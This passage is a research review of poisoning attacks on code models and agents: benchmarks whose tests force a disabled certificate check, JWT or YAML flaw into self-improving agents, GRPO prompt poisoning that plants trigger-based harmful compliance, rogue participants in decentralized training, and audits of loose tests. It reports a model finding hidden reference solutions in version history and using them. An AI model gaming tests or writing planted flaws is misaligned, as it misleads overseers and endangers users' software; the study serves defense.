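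Finally, the model may already have the insecure habit when reinforcement learning begins, from poisoned pretraining data or from ordinary public code. A test that doesn't check security neither systematically strengthens nor weakens that habit. Tasks that never bring the habit out, as was probably the case in Hu and colleagues' GRPO stage, can't directly penalize it. A reward that opposes the behavior can suppress it. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that later training on clean human preference data reduced a planted habit of answering harmful requests to nearly zero. The habit came back when the preference data was poisoned too, even with amounts of poison that had little effect on their own.

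That training rewarded answers according to human preferences, so it doesn't show how well test-based rewards would remove insecure code. The arithmetic suggests they could fail against a strong habit. If the model writes the insecure pattern in all eight answers, a good security test fails all eight and every advantage is again zero, so the test can only push the model toward secure code that it sometimes writes.

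## Experiments that poison benchmarks and reinforcement learning data

GRPO's update rule implies that a test passable only by insecure code pushes a model toward insecure code, as long as the model sometimes writes it. In the closest published trial of such tests, Roesner and Kohno poisoned the benchmarks that self-improving coding agents used to measure their progress, then counted how often the improved agents wrote insecure code for ordinary requests. Each agent's model kept the same weights, so the experiment is only analogous to reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues did train weights with GRPO on poisoned data, but they planted compliance with harmful requests rather than insecure code.

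### Agents that improve themselves

A coding agent is a language model plus a program that gives it instructions and tools and runs the commands it writes. The three agents in the study improve the program but not the model. Each one attempts the tasks in a benchmark, examines the record of its attempts, changes its program and tries again, usually building on the highest-scoring version.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) writes new tools for itself and keeps a family tree of its versions. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) rewrites its own instructions, and three language-model reviewers comment on each change. Hyperagents, a successor to the DGM, has a task agent that writes the code and a meta agent that rewrites the task agent's instructions. All three are research systems, and Roesner and Kohno know of no production code that came from them.

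The attacker supplies the benchmark, including its tests, but can't modify the agent or the model. The agent starts out clean, and the attack succeeds if later versions write the flaw into their code on held-out tasks that don't call for it. The paper's title refers to a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who described a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) that inserts a backdoor into the programs it translates, including new versions of itself. Recompiling from clean source code therefore doesn't remove the backdoor. Roesner and Kohno asked whether a self-improving agent could pass a flaw on to later versions in the same way.

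### Five flaws and the tests that spread them

They made a poisoned and a clean benchmark for each of five flaws, with five small Python tasks in each. The first flaw, a missing access check, lets any user read restricted records. The second is calculating a formula with Python's eval function, which also runs any code an attacker hides in the formula. The third, an unchecked redirect, lets an approved web address forward the program to an unapproved one. The fourth is the disabled certificate check, and the fifth is a hidden "export" mode that returns every record instead of the one requested.

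A full run of the DGM takes roughly a thousand calls to the model, so they screened the flaws first. The unimproved agent attempted each task twice. The model then read the record of those attempts and proposed an improvement, 40 times per flaw. These are the results with Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Flaw | Flawed programs, poisoned tasks | Flawed programs, clean tasks | Proposals that included the flaw |
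|---|---|---|---|
| Missing access check | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 40 |
| Formula passed to eval | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 40 |
| Unchecked redirect | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 40 |
| Disabled certificate check | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 40 |
| Hidden export mode | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 40 |

The proposals from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, followed the same pattern. Both models readily wrote the first three flaws on the poisoned tasks but hardly ever turned them into a general tool. For the formula tasks, gpt-oss-120b proposed a safe version of eval.

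The tests for those three flaws accept both secure and insecure programs. An agent changes itself to fix failures, so a secure program that passes gives it no reason to change. In the certificate benchmark, however, a program can pass only if it turns the check off. Roesner and Kohno had hoped to include a flaw without rewarding it, which would be harder to notice, but they found that the benchmarks that forced the flaw were the most effective.

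The model also has to write the secure version by default. If it already turned certificate checks off, it would pass the poisoned tasks from the start, and training on them would not push it to change. The flaw also must not break ordinary programs, or the agent's score on honest tasks would fall.

Even tests that require the flaw may not be enough to make agents write it reliably on new tasks. When the export benchmark's tests ignored the hidden mode, the improved DGM agents never wrote it on held-out tasks. In a version whose tests required it, one of two runs with Qwen3.5 produced an agent that wrote it in 12 of 30 held-out programs, and most of the other 18 were too malformed to run. SICA and Hyperagents identified the missing export mode as the cause of their failures, but neither turned this into a general rule in four generations.

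Roesner and Kohno suggest that familiarity explains the difference. Turning off certificate checks is a common idiom that uses Python's standard library, whereas the export mode is custom code. Their explanation fits what Aghakhani and colleagues suspected about flaws that are common in public code.

### Insecure code on ordinary requests

For the certificate flaw, they ran the DGM for 12 generations, SICA for four and Hyperagents for five, in most cases twice on the poisoned benchmark and twice on the clean one. Each resulting agent then solved ten held-out tasks three times, writing code to fetch pages from ordinary public sites, where the secure version works. The table shows how many of the 30 programs from each run turned off the certificate check. Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by Anthropic, was among the strongest models available in late 2025.

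| Agent and model | Runs on the poisoned benchmark | Runs on the clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| DGM with a changed prompt, gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| DGM with a changed prompt, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| DGM with a changed prompt, Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | none reported |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| SICA, Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | none reported |
| Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

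The rates are all or nothing because an agent either acquires a rule and applies it everywhere or doesn't. The 30 programs from one agent are therefore not independent, so the sample size is the number of runs, which is one or two per row. Still, the attack worked in all five runs on SICA and Hyperagents, neither of which needed its prompts changed.

Some rules were narrower than the behavior they produced. In one run, SICA's new instructions mentioned disabling the check for self-signed certificates, which a site issues to itself, but Qwen3.5 also disabled it for public sites with valid certificates. Sonnet 4.5 gave SICA a rule to disable the check "when needed" and then applied the rule to every held-out task.

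The held-out tasks resembled the poisoned ones because both involved fetching web addresses, so Roesner and Kohno added five tasks in which HTTPS was incidental, such as installing a package or looking up a city's coordinates. Across the seven agents that had acquired the flaw, 101 of 105 programs disabled the check when the task description mentioned HTTPS, and 92 of 105 did when HTTPS appeared only in the web address. The original agents never disabled the check.

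The programs also did what the tasks required. Unlike in the study by Oh and colleagues, no person helped write them.

### Why the DGM's own prompt blocked the attack

The DGM results come from a system that Roesner and Kohno had altered. The original prompt asked the model to propose improvements to general coding abilities and avoid fixes for particular tasks. In early trials with that prompt, the DGM improved its file editing and testing routines but never made a tool that wrote insecure code.

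The DGM's designers wrote these prompt restrictions to keep the agent from specializing in its benchmark, not to make it secure. But the attack depends on that specialization, because the agent has to learn something peculiar to the poisoned tasks and carry it into its other work. Roesner and Kohno removed the restrictions and encouraged the agent to build reusable tools for recurring problems, including tools that write code into a solution. A real attacker couldn't make these changes, so the DGM rows show what the altered system would do, not that the published one is vulnerable. SICA and Hyperagents have open-ended prompts without such restrictions.

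The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt, since the agents also differed in other ways and didn't all use the same models. With gpt-oss-120b, the altered DGM made a tool that was insecure by default in one run, but never used it. Sonnet 4.5 made tools for the DGM that searched for trusted certificates or turned off the certificate check only on request, but it acquired the flaw in SICA and Hyperagents. A secure result in one agent is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave in another.

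### Forged logins and unsafe YAML files

Roesner and Kohno then looked for other flaws with the same properties. They gave their list of properties to Claude Code, which suggested candidates and built benchmarks under their direction. Two of these partly worked.

The first involves JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), signed data that websites often use to recognize a logged-in user. A program that skips the signature check accepts forged tokens, so an attacker can pose as someone else. The poisoned tasks supplied keys that didn't match the signatures, so a program that checked the signatures would fail. The second is unsafe YAML loading.

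| Insecure programs on held-out tasks | DGM with a changed prompt, Qwen3.5-397B | SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JWT signature check turned off | 43 of 48 | 15 of 48 | 35 of 48 |
| Unsafe YAML loading | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The original agents never wrote code with either flaw on these tasks. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences between agents could be due to chance.

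The YAML figures also combine two levels of danger. The DGM agent used the loader that can run an attacker's code directly. SICA and Hyperagents used an intermediate one, FullLoader, which can't do this in current versions of PyYAML but can still be dangerous in some applications. Certificate checking has no intermediate option, which may be why those results were cleaner.

### Further improvement on clean tasks

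To test whether the certificate flaw would disappear by itself, Roesner and Kohno let one affected agent of each kind keep improving on four benchmarks. Each figure is the number of insecure programs out of 30.

| Benchmark for further improvement | DGM with a changed prompt | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, as before | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean version of the same tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
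| General security benchmark with an added certificate task | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Benchmark written to counter this poison | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean version had no effect because its tests accept programs with and without the check, so an agent that already has the flaw would not score higher without it.

The general security benchmark, CWEval, tests both function and security, so its failure is more surprising. The description of the added certificate task mentioned neither HTTPS nor security, and the program received the web address only at run time. The agent therefore often didn't apply its HTTPS rule, and it passed the task about half the time. It still applied the rule to the held-out tasks, where HTTPS was visible. The GRPO stage in the work of Hu and colleagues probably left their backdoor in place for the same reason.

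Only the benchmark written with knowledge of the poison helped, and it didn't always remove the cause. Hyperagents deleted the rule, SICA limited it to tasks that mention self-signed certificates, and the DGM built a secure tool but kept the insecure one and still sometimes used it. A company that doesn't know which flaw to look for would have trouble writing such a benchmark.

### Defenses inside the agents

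SICA's three reviewers did not stop the attack. In the Qwen3.5 runs, all three supported disabling certificate checks everywhere, and their objections were about complexity and testing. In the Sonnet 4.5 run, the model proposing the changes called the rule a "security anti-pattern" and suggested narrowing it. The reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the rule stayed.

Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer to SICA and told it to veto insecure changes. The reviewer first approved the rule on the grounds that it applied only to test environments, and half of the held-out programs from that version were insecure. In the next generation, the reviewer rejected the change and required the agent to try a verified connection before falling back to an unverified one. All the held-out programs were then secure. The fallback is a poor rule, though, because an attacker on the network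 can make the verified attempt fail. A single experiment with one model supports only the conclusion that a security reviewer can help. Roesner and Kohno suggest a veto that ignores the benchmark score.

They also tried requests that hinted at security, such as one for a function named secure_fetch. The agents with the JWT flaw solved every such task safely. Results varied for the agents with the certificate flaw, and a Hyperagents version with Sonnet 4.5 still reliably disabled the certificate check in secure_fetch.

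A stronger model isn't a dependable defense either. In early runs, Sonnet 4.5 found the hidden tests and reference solutions in the task folders' version history and used them. The researchers note that its skill at finding the answers made it more vulnerable, because the reference solutions contained the flaw. They closed this leak before the main experiments.

A static analyzer would have easily caught these agents, since they turn the check off openly. Roesner and Kohno expect attackers to look for subtler flaws, although these may also be harder to plant. They recommend that developers of self-improving agents add their own trusted benchmark that rewards security, so that an outside benchmark is never the only influence on how the agents change.

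### What carries over to training weights

In both self-improvement and RLVR, the score determines which behavior spreads. GRPO can reinforce a flaw only if the model sometimes writes it, and the certificate benchmark meets this condition because the original agents disabled the check in 4 of 10 attempts at the poisoned tasks. At that rate, about 98% of GRPO groups of eight programs would contain both secure and insecure ones, so nearly every group would train the model toward insecure code.

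How the model would behave on other tasks is less clear. A self-improving agent reads an error message, works out the cause and writes a rule in English, which the model then applies too widely. GRPO has no such step and only makes successful programs more likely given their tasks. The model might also turn off certificate checks on requests about ordinary websites, or it might learn to do so only when a server's certificate fails, as some of Sonnet 4.5's tools did.

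An agent's tools and instructions are text, so a developer can find the offending rule and delete it. Insecure behavior learned in the weights is also harder to detect, because a developer can find it only by testing the model's output, and the CWEval result shows that a test can miss it.

All five tasks in each poisoned benchmark served the attack, whereas an RLVR training set may have thousands of tasks from many sources. Roesner and Kohno leave open whether the attack works when ordinary tasks dilute the poisoned ones.

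### Poisoned prompts with an honest verifier

Guo and colleagues did mix poisoned prompts into a larger training set. They trained five open models with GRPO on mathematics, science and code, with eight answers per task. For code, they added 200 poisoned prompts to 10,000 clean programming problems, just under 2% of the total. Their abstract gives the share as less than 2%, which is right for code and science, but it was about 2.4% for the smaller mathematics set. The verifier worked as intended throughout.

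The table gives the attack success rates for the code task, as the percentage of harmful requests with the trigger for which at least one of eight answers was harmful:

| Model | Before training | After clean training | After poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 12.1 | 13.0 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 13.9 | 15.2 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 10.1 | 10.8 | 62.8 |
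| Mistral, 7 billion | 24.6 | 25.8 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 9.0 | 11.4 | 76.3 |

A single answer would be harmful less often. Scores on two programming benchmarks stayed within 0.8 percentage points of those after clean training, so a developer who checked only programming ability would not have noticed the attack. The models' safety scores on requests without the trigger also hardly changed.

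The number of poisoned prompts mattered more than their share, and the attack worked about equally well with different amounts of clean data. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretraining and fine-tuning. During training, harmful answers became more common while the spread of rewards on the poisoned tasks shrank. This agrees with the GRPO formula, in which a group's answers become more alike as one behavior takes over.

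This is the most direct comparison available between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned RLVR. On the smallest Qwen model, about 50 fine-tuning examples had as much effect as 200 RLVR prompts. But the behavior spread more to other kinds of tasks after RLVR. With 200 poisoned items each, the attack success rate was 81.9% after RLVR and 38.9% after fine-tuning on two other benchmarks, one for harmful agent tasks and one for risky code. Two defenses designed for backdoors lowered the fine-tuned model's attack success rate on a standard set of harmful requests to 28.5% and 23.5%, but left the RLVR model's at 57.0% and 61.0%.

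These differences may not come from the training method alone. The fine-tuning attack used one made-up word as its trigger, while the RLVR attack used a long passage of instructions. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such a trigger is easier to detect.

The planted behavior was compliance with harmful requests. Even the benchmark of risky code tests whether a model will write harmful software when asked, not whether it will slip a flaw into an unsuspecting user's program. The attack also relies on the model's tendency to refuse, and code models don't refuse to encrypt a file. An attacker who wanted the model to use the insecure ECB mode would need another way to make secure programs fail. A test that only insecure code passes would work, but it would require tampering with the tests, which Guo and colleagues avoided. They say their method is currently limited to removing a model's safeguards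 in general.

### Whether GRPO resists poisoning

In June 2026, Sanderson and colleagues described GRPO as "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction" and left it out of their experiments. GRPO with a rule-based verifier uses no human preference labels, so an attacker has none to corrupt.

That argument is compatible with the results of Guo and colleagues, who poisoned the tasks, because developers may take tasks, starter code and tests from outside even when they use no preference labels. The argument depends on the verifier more than on GRPO, which can use any score. If a developer scored the answers with a reward model (a model trained on human preferences), training would again depend on labels that an attacker could poison. Neither paper tested a corrupted verifier. The claim about preference data doesn't establish that RLVR is safe from poisoning.

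Earlier attacks on this stage of training targeted human feedback. The attacker reverses some of the preference labels and adds a trigger to the requests, so that the model learns to favor harmful answers when the trigger is present. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier work in which poisoning 1% to 5% of the data was enough. In one example, a 2024 attack by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, a single word made a model comply with harmful requests. The attack introduced in *GREAT* used direct preference optimization, which needs no reward model, and made models give harmful answers to violent requests written in an angry tone.

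Later experiments suggest that poisoning a reward model is harder than this summary implies. Sanderson and colleagues reversed 5% of the preference pairs used to train a reward model, then trained with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. This had almost no effect unless they had also poisoned the fine-tuning data. Guo and colleagues also found human feedback the hardest of their three poisoning routes.

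A poisoned test might be more effective than poisoned labels. A reward model has to learn the attacker's preference from a small share of its examples and may learn it badly, while a test applies its rule exactly. This is an inference, because nobody has compared the two. These studies of human feedback measured harmful answers, not vulnerable code. The nearest exception is LLM Hypnosis, which used multiple-choice questions about certificate checks.

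### Training on answers from other people's computers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an attacker can normally poison only the tasks and tests, because the model writes the answers. Decentralized training weakens that protection because several participants, possibly strangers, generate answers on their own computers and everyone trains on the combined set. A dishonest participant can submit answers that the model never wrote.

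*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested this with four copies of a model, one belonging to the attacker. The code attack used a 1.5-billion-parameter coding version of Qwen2.5. The attacker's programs solved their problems correctly but also imported a library that the attacker could control. The import works in ordinary use, and the attacker can add malicious code to the library after developers release the model.

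Within 100 training steps, more than half of the programs from the honest copies contained the import, although the attack didn't change the verifier. All tokens of an answer share one advantage, so training reinforced the harmless-looking import as much as the code that solved the problem. Blagoev and colleagues think the rate stayed lower than in their other attacks partly because many problems didn't need any function from the library. An attack that inserted a fixed phrase into answers to mathematics problems reached almost 100%.

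Two defenses stopped the code attack, though the attackers did not try to get around either one. The first checks whether the current model could plausibly have produced each token of a submitted answer, and it works only if all participants train identical copies of the model. The second uses a separate model to judge each answer and gives no reward to those judged malicious. This judge accepted only about 75% of a sample of good, honest solutions to mathematics problems, so it would discard useful training data.

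This is the closest published case to a model learning insecure code through GRPO, because the attack changed the model's weights and the payload was a vulnerability in working code. But the attacker wrote the poisoned answers, as in attacks on fine-tuning, so a company that trains on its own computers and generates its own answers isn't exposed to this attack.

### No direct test of poisoned rewards

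As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a model's weights on poisoned tests and then measured how often the model wrote vulnerable code. Roesner and Kohno poisoned the tests and measured vulnerable code, but they didn't train weights. Guo and colleagues trained weights, but they poisoned the prompts and measured harmful compliance. Blagoev and colleagues trained weights and planted a risky import, but they did so through the answers, not the tests.

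Syros and colleagues come close to poisoning reinforcement learning. Their attack includes a GRPO stage that restores the agent's general ability, and they mention that the attacker could shape its reward to keep the planted action frequent. But the attacker runs that stage, and fine-tuning has already planted the behavior.

These neighboring experiments suggest that poisoned tests would probably work in RLVR, at least for a flaw that the model already writes occasionally. The certificate flaw spread through scores alone, and GRPO made a rare behavior common with 200 prompts among 10,000 tasks. The evidence is much weaker on whether a flaw learned from a few forcing tests would appear in responses to ordinary requests. It did in self-improving agents, but those agents had a written rule to apply.

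A direct experiment would train the same model twice with GRPO, once on clean tasks and once on a set in which a small share of the tests accepts only insecure code. Both models would write programs for neutral held-out tasks, and functional and security tests would score the programs. A third training run, with tests that accept both secure and insecure code, would show how much insecure code appears without any attack. That comparison matters because training sets contain loose tests by accident, as *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) documents.

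## Audits of the tests used to train and score models

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, first posted in June 2026 and revised in November, Shreshth Rajan measured how often test suites that nobody has tampered with accept bad code. Rajan looked for flaws in tests and training data that others had released.

### Tests that accept a wrong fix

Much of the audit concerns SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. Each task gives a model a description of the problem, called the issue, and the code from before the fix. The model writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) and passes if the project's tests succeed. Each task also includes the developers' own patch as the reference fix.

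Rajan took 49 tasks from two projects and had Claude Sonnet 4 write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. The model was given the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. Of its 127 patches, 25 passed, on 14 of the tasks.

A patch that passes the tests may be correct, so Rajan compared each one with the reference fix. Rajan first removed copies of the fix, using a text comparison that ignored spacing and comments. For each remaining patch, another model wrote a small program that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran this program on both the reference fix and the patch, and counted the patch as wrong if any result differed. On three of the 14 tasks, only the correct fix had passed, which left 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) with tests that accept a wrong patch.

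With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the share averaged 57.8% over three runs. The tests were the same, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests.

Both figures are high estimates, because a patch that differs from the reference on an obscure input may be a legitimate alternative. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue mentions lowers the shares to 8.2% and 21.8%. The attacker also saw an excerpt of the answer, which a model in training would not see. Without the excerpt, Sonnet 5.5's share was 32.0%. The 49 tasks came from the start of the dataset and cover two of its 12 projects, so they are not a random sample.

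One accepted patch was supposed to pass a user's certificate settings to a database program. It did so only when the certificate file had the name used in the test, so settings that named any other file would have had no effect.

Tests in newer benchmarks also miss wrong code. After the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, wrong patches from Sonnet 5.5 still passed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One task called for a security option that rejects untrusted arguments, but the patch rejected only the two arguments that appear in the tests.

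Models that are trying to solve a task use such holes much less. On DeepSWE, another recent benchmark, Rajan found a hole in 9 of 112 tasks. But among 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, a strict review by language models confirmed only 12 as wrong, which Rajan calls a lower bound. An audit called TestJack, which generates extra tests for each passing attempt, refuted 43.5% of the DeepSWE attempts it checked. The two audits used different models and rules, so the share of wrong passes depends heavily on what counts as wrong. For reinforcement learning, the patches that models submit matter more than the holes an attacker can find.

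### Insecure code that a test let into training data

Rajan also checked data that had already been used to train a model. SWE-smith is a collection of tasks made by inserting bugs into working projects, so the original code is the reference fix. The SWE-smith team released 5,016 trajectories (records of an agent working on these tasks) and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on them. The set included only trajectories whose patches passed the tests.

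Rajan ran 873 of these patches, one per task, alongside the reference fixes. On some input, 60.7% behaved differently, and 19.4% (169 patches) did so on a case that the issue describes. Some of those differences are harmless, such as a different output order. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed all 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked 32 others as wrong, so the share is 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either verdict is enough. The same procedure gave 5.4% in a second public training set, R2E-Gym.

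No person labeled any of these cases. The models that wrote the comparison programs and reviewed the results are all Claude models and may share blind spots. The 873 patches came from only 12 of the collection's 123 projects, and Rajan did not pick those 12 at random.

One of the wrong fixes concerns OAuth, a protocol that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. The program gets a token, which works like a temporary key, from a web address called the token endpoint. The accepted patch dropped two of the endpoint's checks, one for HTTPS and one for the method used to sign the request. Without the HTTPS check, the server can send tokens over an unencrypted connection, where anyone on the network can copy them. Without the other check, it may accept requests signed with methods it should reject. The patch doesn't affect programs that use HTTPS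 and sign their requests properly, which is presumably why the tests passed.

This is the same kind of flaw as a missing path check or a disabled certificate check, but no attacker was involved. A model left out two checks, the tests didn't include a request that should fail, and the patch went into the training data as a good example. Rajan mentions the case only briefly and doesn't count how many of the 60 wrong fixes are security flaws. R2E-Gym contains at least one similar case, a patch that shared a cookie with every subdomain of a site despite a setting meant to prevent that. Cookies often hold login sessions, so a less trusted subdomain might be able to take over a user's account.

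An audit like this can't establish intent. The OAuth project's maintainers may never have thought of testing an unencrypted request, but a saboteur who removed such a test would leave the same test suite. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need the history of the test files and some knowledge of who changed them.

The audit also does not show what a model learns from loose tests. The SWE-smith model was fine-tuned, so the tests only determined which patches it was trained to copy. In GRPO, the effect of the OAuth patch would depend on how other attempts at the same task scored. Rajan measured whether wrong patches can pass, but did not compare their pass rate with that of correct patches, and makes no claim about training. The paper cites one experiment on the question, which trained a model with GRPO on short Python exercises and found a difference of 0.20 points on held-out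 problems, but such exercises leave little room for security flaws.

### Tests that reject a correct fix

Under GRPO, a test that rejects correct code can do more harm than one that accepts everything, because it can fail secure programs. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified had tests that reject correct solutions, and in February 2026 it explained why it no longer evaluates models on the benchmark.

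Rajan found the same fault in new tests that a language model wrote to block the wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference fix. One was for a function in the web toolkit Django that neutralizes HTML code in text, the kind of protection that the template payload of Aghakhani and colleagues bypassed. The test wrongly required the function to turn neutralized text back into HTML. A language model acting as judge had approved this test, and only running it on the reference fix exposed the mistake.

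An automated pipeline accidentally produced a test that the secure version of a function fails. The test might not have taught a model anything, because Django's own tests would presumably reject a function that no longer neutralizes HTML, so no program would pass both. But a suite without Django's tests would have rewarded the unsafe version.

Some builders of training sets now look for both faults. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) describe 5,545 tasks that they used to train a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi with GRPO. A reviewing agent looks for wrong solutions that pass and correct solutions that fail, and they discard the task if it finds either. The pipeline also removes any check that the task statement doesn't support, so that different correct solutions can pass. This is sensible for functional testing, but if a statement doesn't mention hostile input, the pipeline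 could remove tests that send it as unsupported, including the kind that the OAuth task needed.

### How often working code is insecure

To measure how often current models write insecure code, which a few bad patches in a training set don't show, researchers use benchmarks that run functional and security tests on the same program. One of them, CWEval, has 119 small tasks in five languages. Each task leaves room for one particular weakness, and its description doesn't mention security.

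*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* reports results for 32 models on CWEval, with 100 programs per task. Of every 100 programs from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model released in February 2026, about 94 passed the functional tests and 66 passed both the functional and security tests, a secure-and-correct rate of 66%. The other 28 working programs were insecure, which is 28% of all programs and about 30% of the working ones. Studies report either of these shares, so it helps to check which one a figure refers to.

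Among the newest flagship models of seven companies, the share of programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In every family, the newest model wrote secure, correct programs more often than the model two versions earlier. If training on functional tests steadily made code less secure, newer models would probably have done so less often. This is weak evidence, though, because developers change many things between versions.

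The averages don't show how widely results vary between flaws. Almost all working programs from nearly every model were open to log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in a program's log. Almost every working program that the newest DeepSeek models wrote for the relevant tasks loaded untrusted data unsafely. Results also vary by language. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8's rate of code that is both secure and correct was 84% in Python and 26% in Go.

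CWEval checks each program for only one weakness, as *MACGen* (2026) points out, so a program that passes may have others. BaxBench asks for a complete web application backend and then attacks it in several ways. In one run of 28 tasks in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), 26 applications worked and 17 of those withstood every attack, a secure-and-correct rate of 61%. SecCodePLT sorts programs into failing, working but insecure, and working and secure. Le and colleagues used an extended version of it to test small open models trained with GRPO. Even with a security score added to the reward, the secure-and-correct rate on 164 held-out tasks ranged from 29% to 77%.

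The lowest rates of secure and correct code come from larger programs. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) has 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. In each task, an agent has to rewrite a function, a whole file or a larger part of a project from a specification that never mentions security. Six leading agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but passed both the functional and security tests on only 16.4% to 25.1%. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, passed both on 113 tasks.

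These rates are not estimates for everyday requests, because every task in the benchmark reproduces a place where real programmers had made a security mistake, and the team favored difficult cases. Many ordinary requests give no opportunity for such a mistake. Some failures also occurred because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's public code from memory, including the vulnerability.

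Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 had to rebuild a Java class that imports YAML files. It wrote its own checks, eventually 33, and fixed a bug they revealed. The class then passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests because it used the unsafe default loader, which matches a flaw that Aghakhani and colleagues planted. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe loader for the same task and passed all the tests.

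Security tests can also be too lenient. Wu, Ge and colleagues took most of their scenarios from an existing collection and found that many of its tests searched the program's text instead of running it. Sometimes a program could pass by including the right comment. Five security experts rewrote the tests so that each one carries out an actual attack.

### Telling a poisoned model from a careless one

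High baseline rates make a modest poisoning attack hard to detect. Suppose that an ordinary model writes working but insecure code in 28% of its programs, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on CWEval, and that poisoning raises this to 31%. An investigator who has both models collects n programs from each and compares the shares. A standard approximation for the number needed is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²,

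where p is the clean model's rate and q is the poisoned model's. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p = 0.28 and q = 0.31, the result is

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.2016 + 0.2139) / 0.0009 ≈ 3,620

programs from each model. The table gives approximate values of n for other cases.

| Increase caused by the poison | Clean rate of 13% | Clean rate of 28% |
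|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2,160 | 3,620 |
| 10 points | 230 | 340 |
| 30 points | 31 | 39 |

If the clean model never wrote the flaw, a single insecure program would be enough to raise suspicion. If the suspect model writes the flaw in 3% of its programs, a sample of 53 has an 80% chance of containing at least one with the flaw, since 1 − 0.97⁵³ ≈ 0.80.

The formula treats every program as independent, which is too optimistic when a model answers the same task many times and tends to repeat the same mistake. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, the share of working but insecure programs differed by 2.7 points between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote 11,900 programs, but for only 119 tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.49). Two copies of one model that differ only in the poison would probably have more similar results on each task, which would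 make the comparison more precise.

Without a clean copy of its model, a company can compare the model only with an earlier version or a competitor's, and their scores differ by much more than three points for reasons unrelated to poisoning. The wording of the request can also change a score by more than three points. When Wu, Ge and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the secure-and-correct rate of GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 24.7% to 46.2%.

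Testing one flaw at a time detects a narrow poison better than a broad evaluation does. If 3% of the tasks in a broad evaluation involve fetching web pages, a poison that makes the model turn off the certificate check on all of them raises the overall rate of insecure code by only three points. On a set of only such tasks, the rate would jump from near zero to 100%, as it did for the agents in Roesner and Kohno's study. But the investigator has to guess the right flaw. Checking each of CWEval's 31 weakness types separately at the 5% level would produce one or two false alarms on average for a clean model (31 × 0.05 ≈ 1.6), so each type would need stronger evidence and more programs. And if the trigger appears only in one company's files, a poisoned model tested without those files will pass however many programs it writes.

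## Trials of countermeasures

Researchers have tried filtering a code model's training data, scanning or repairing the finished model, and, in reinforcement learning, adding a security score to the reward. In the trials of filters, scanners and repairs, they planted poison and measured how much of it the defense caught. The models in the reward trials had ordinary insecure habits but no planted poison, so the results don't show whether such a reward would stop an attacker.

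### Filtering the training data

The simplest filter removes anything that looks odd. The poison files for one of Schuster and colleagues' attacks totaled about 180,000 lines on average, and a single repository of that size would stand out because only 1.5% of repositories are as big. But dropping every repository over that size would also remove about 42% of the lines in the training corpus.

A text search would find even the poison of Aghakhani and colleagues, but only if the developer can guess the payload or the trigger.

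A company worried about an attack on its own project could look for outside files that resemble its code. Schuster and colleagues tried this with MOSS, a tool teachers use to catch copied homework. It matched an average of 42 lines between a target's files and the poison files, and 46 between the target's files and randomly chosen ones, so it did not single out the poison files. The researchers expect that searching for the project's few most distinctive lines would work better, but they didn't test this, and it would protect only one project at a time.

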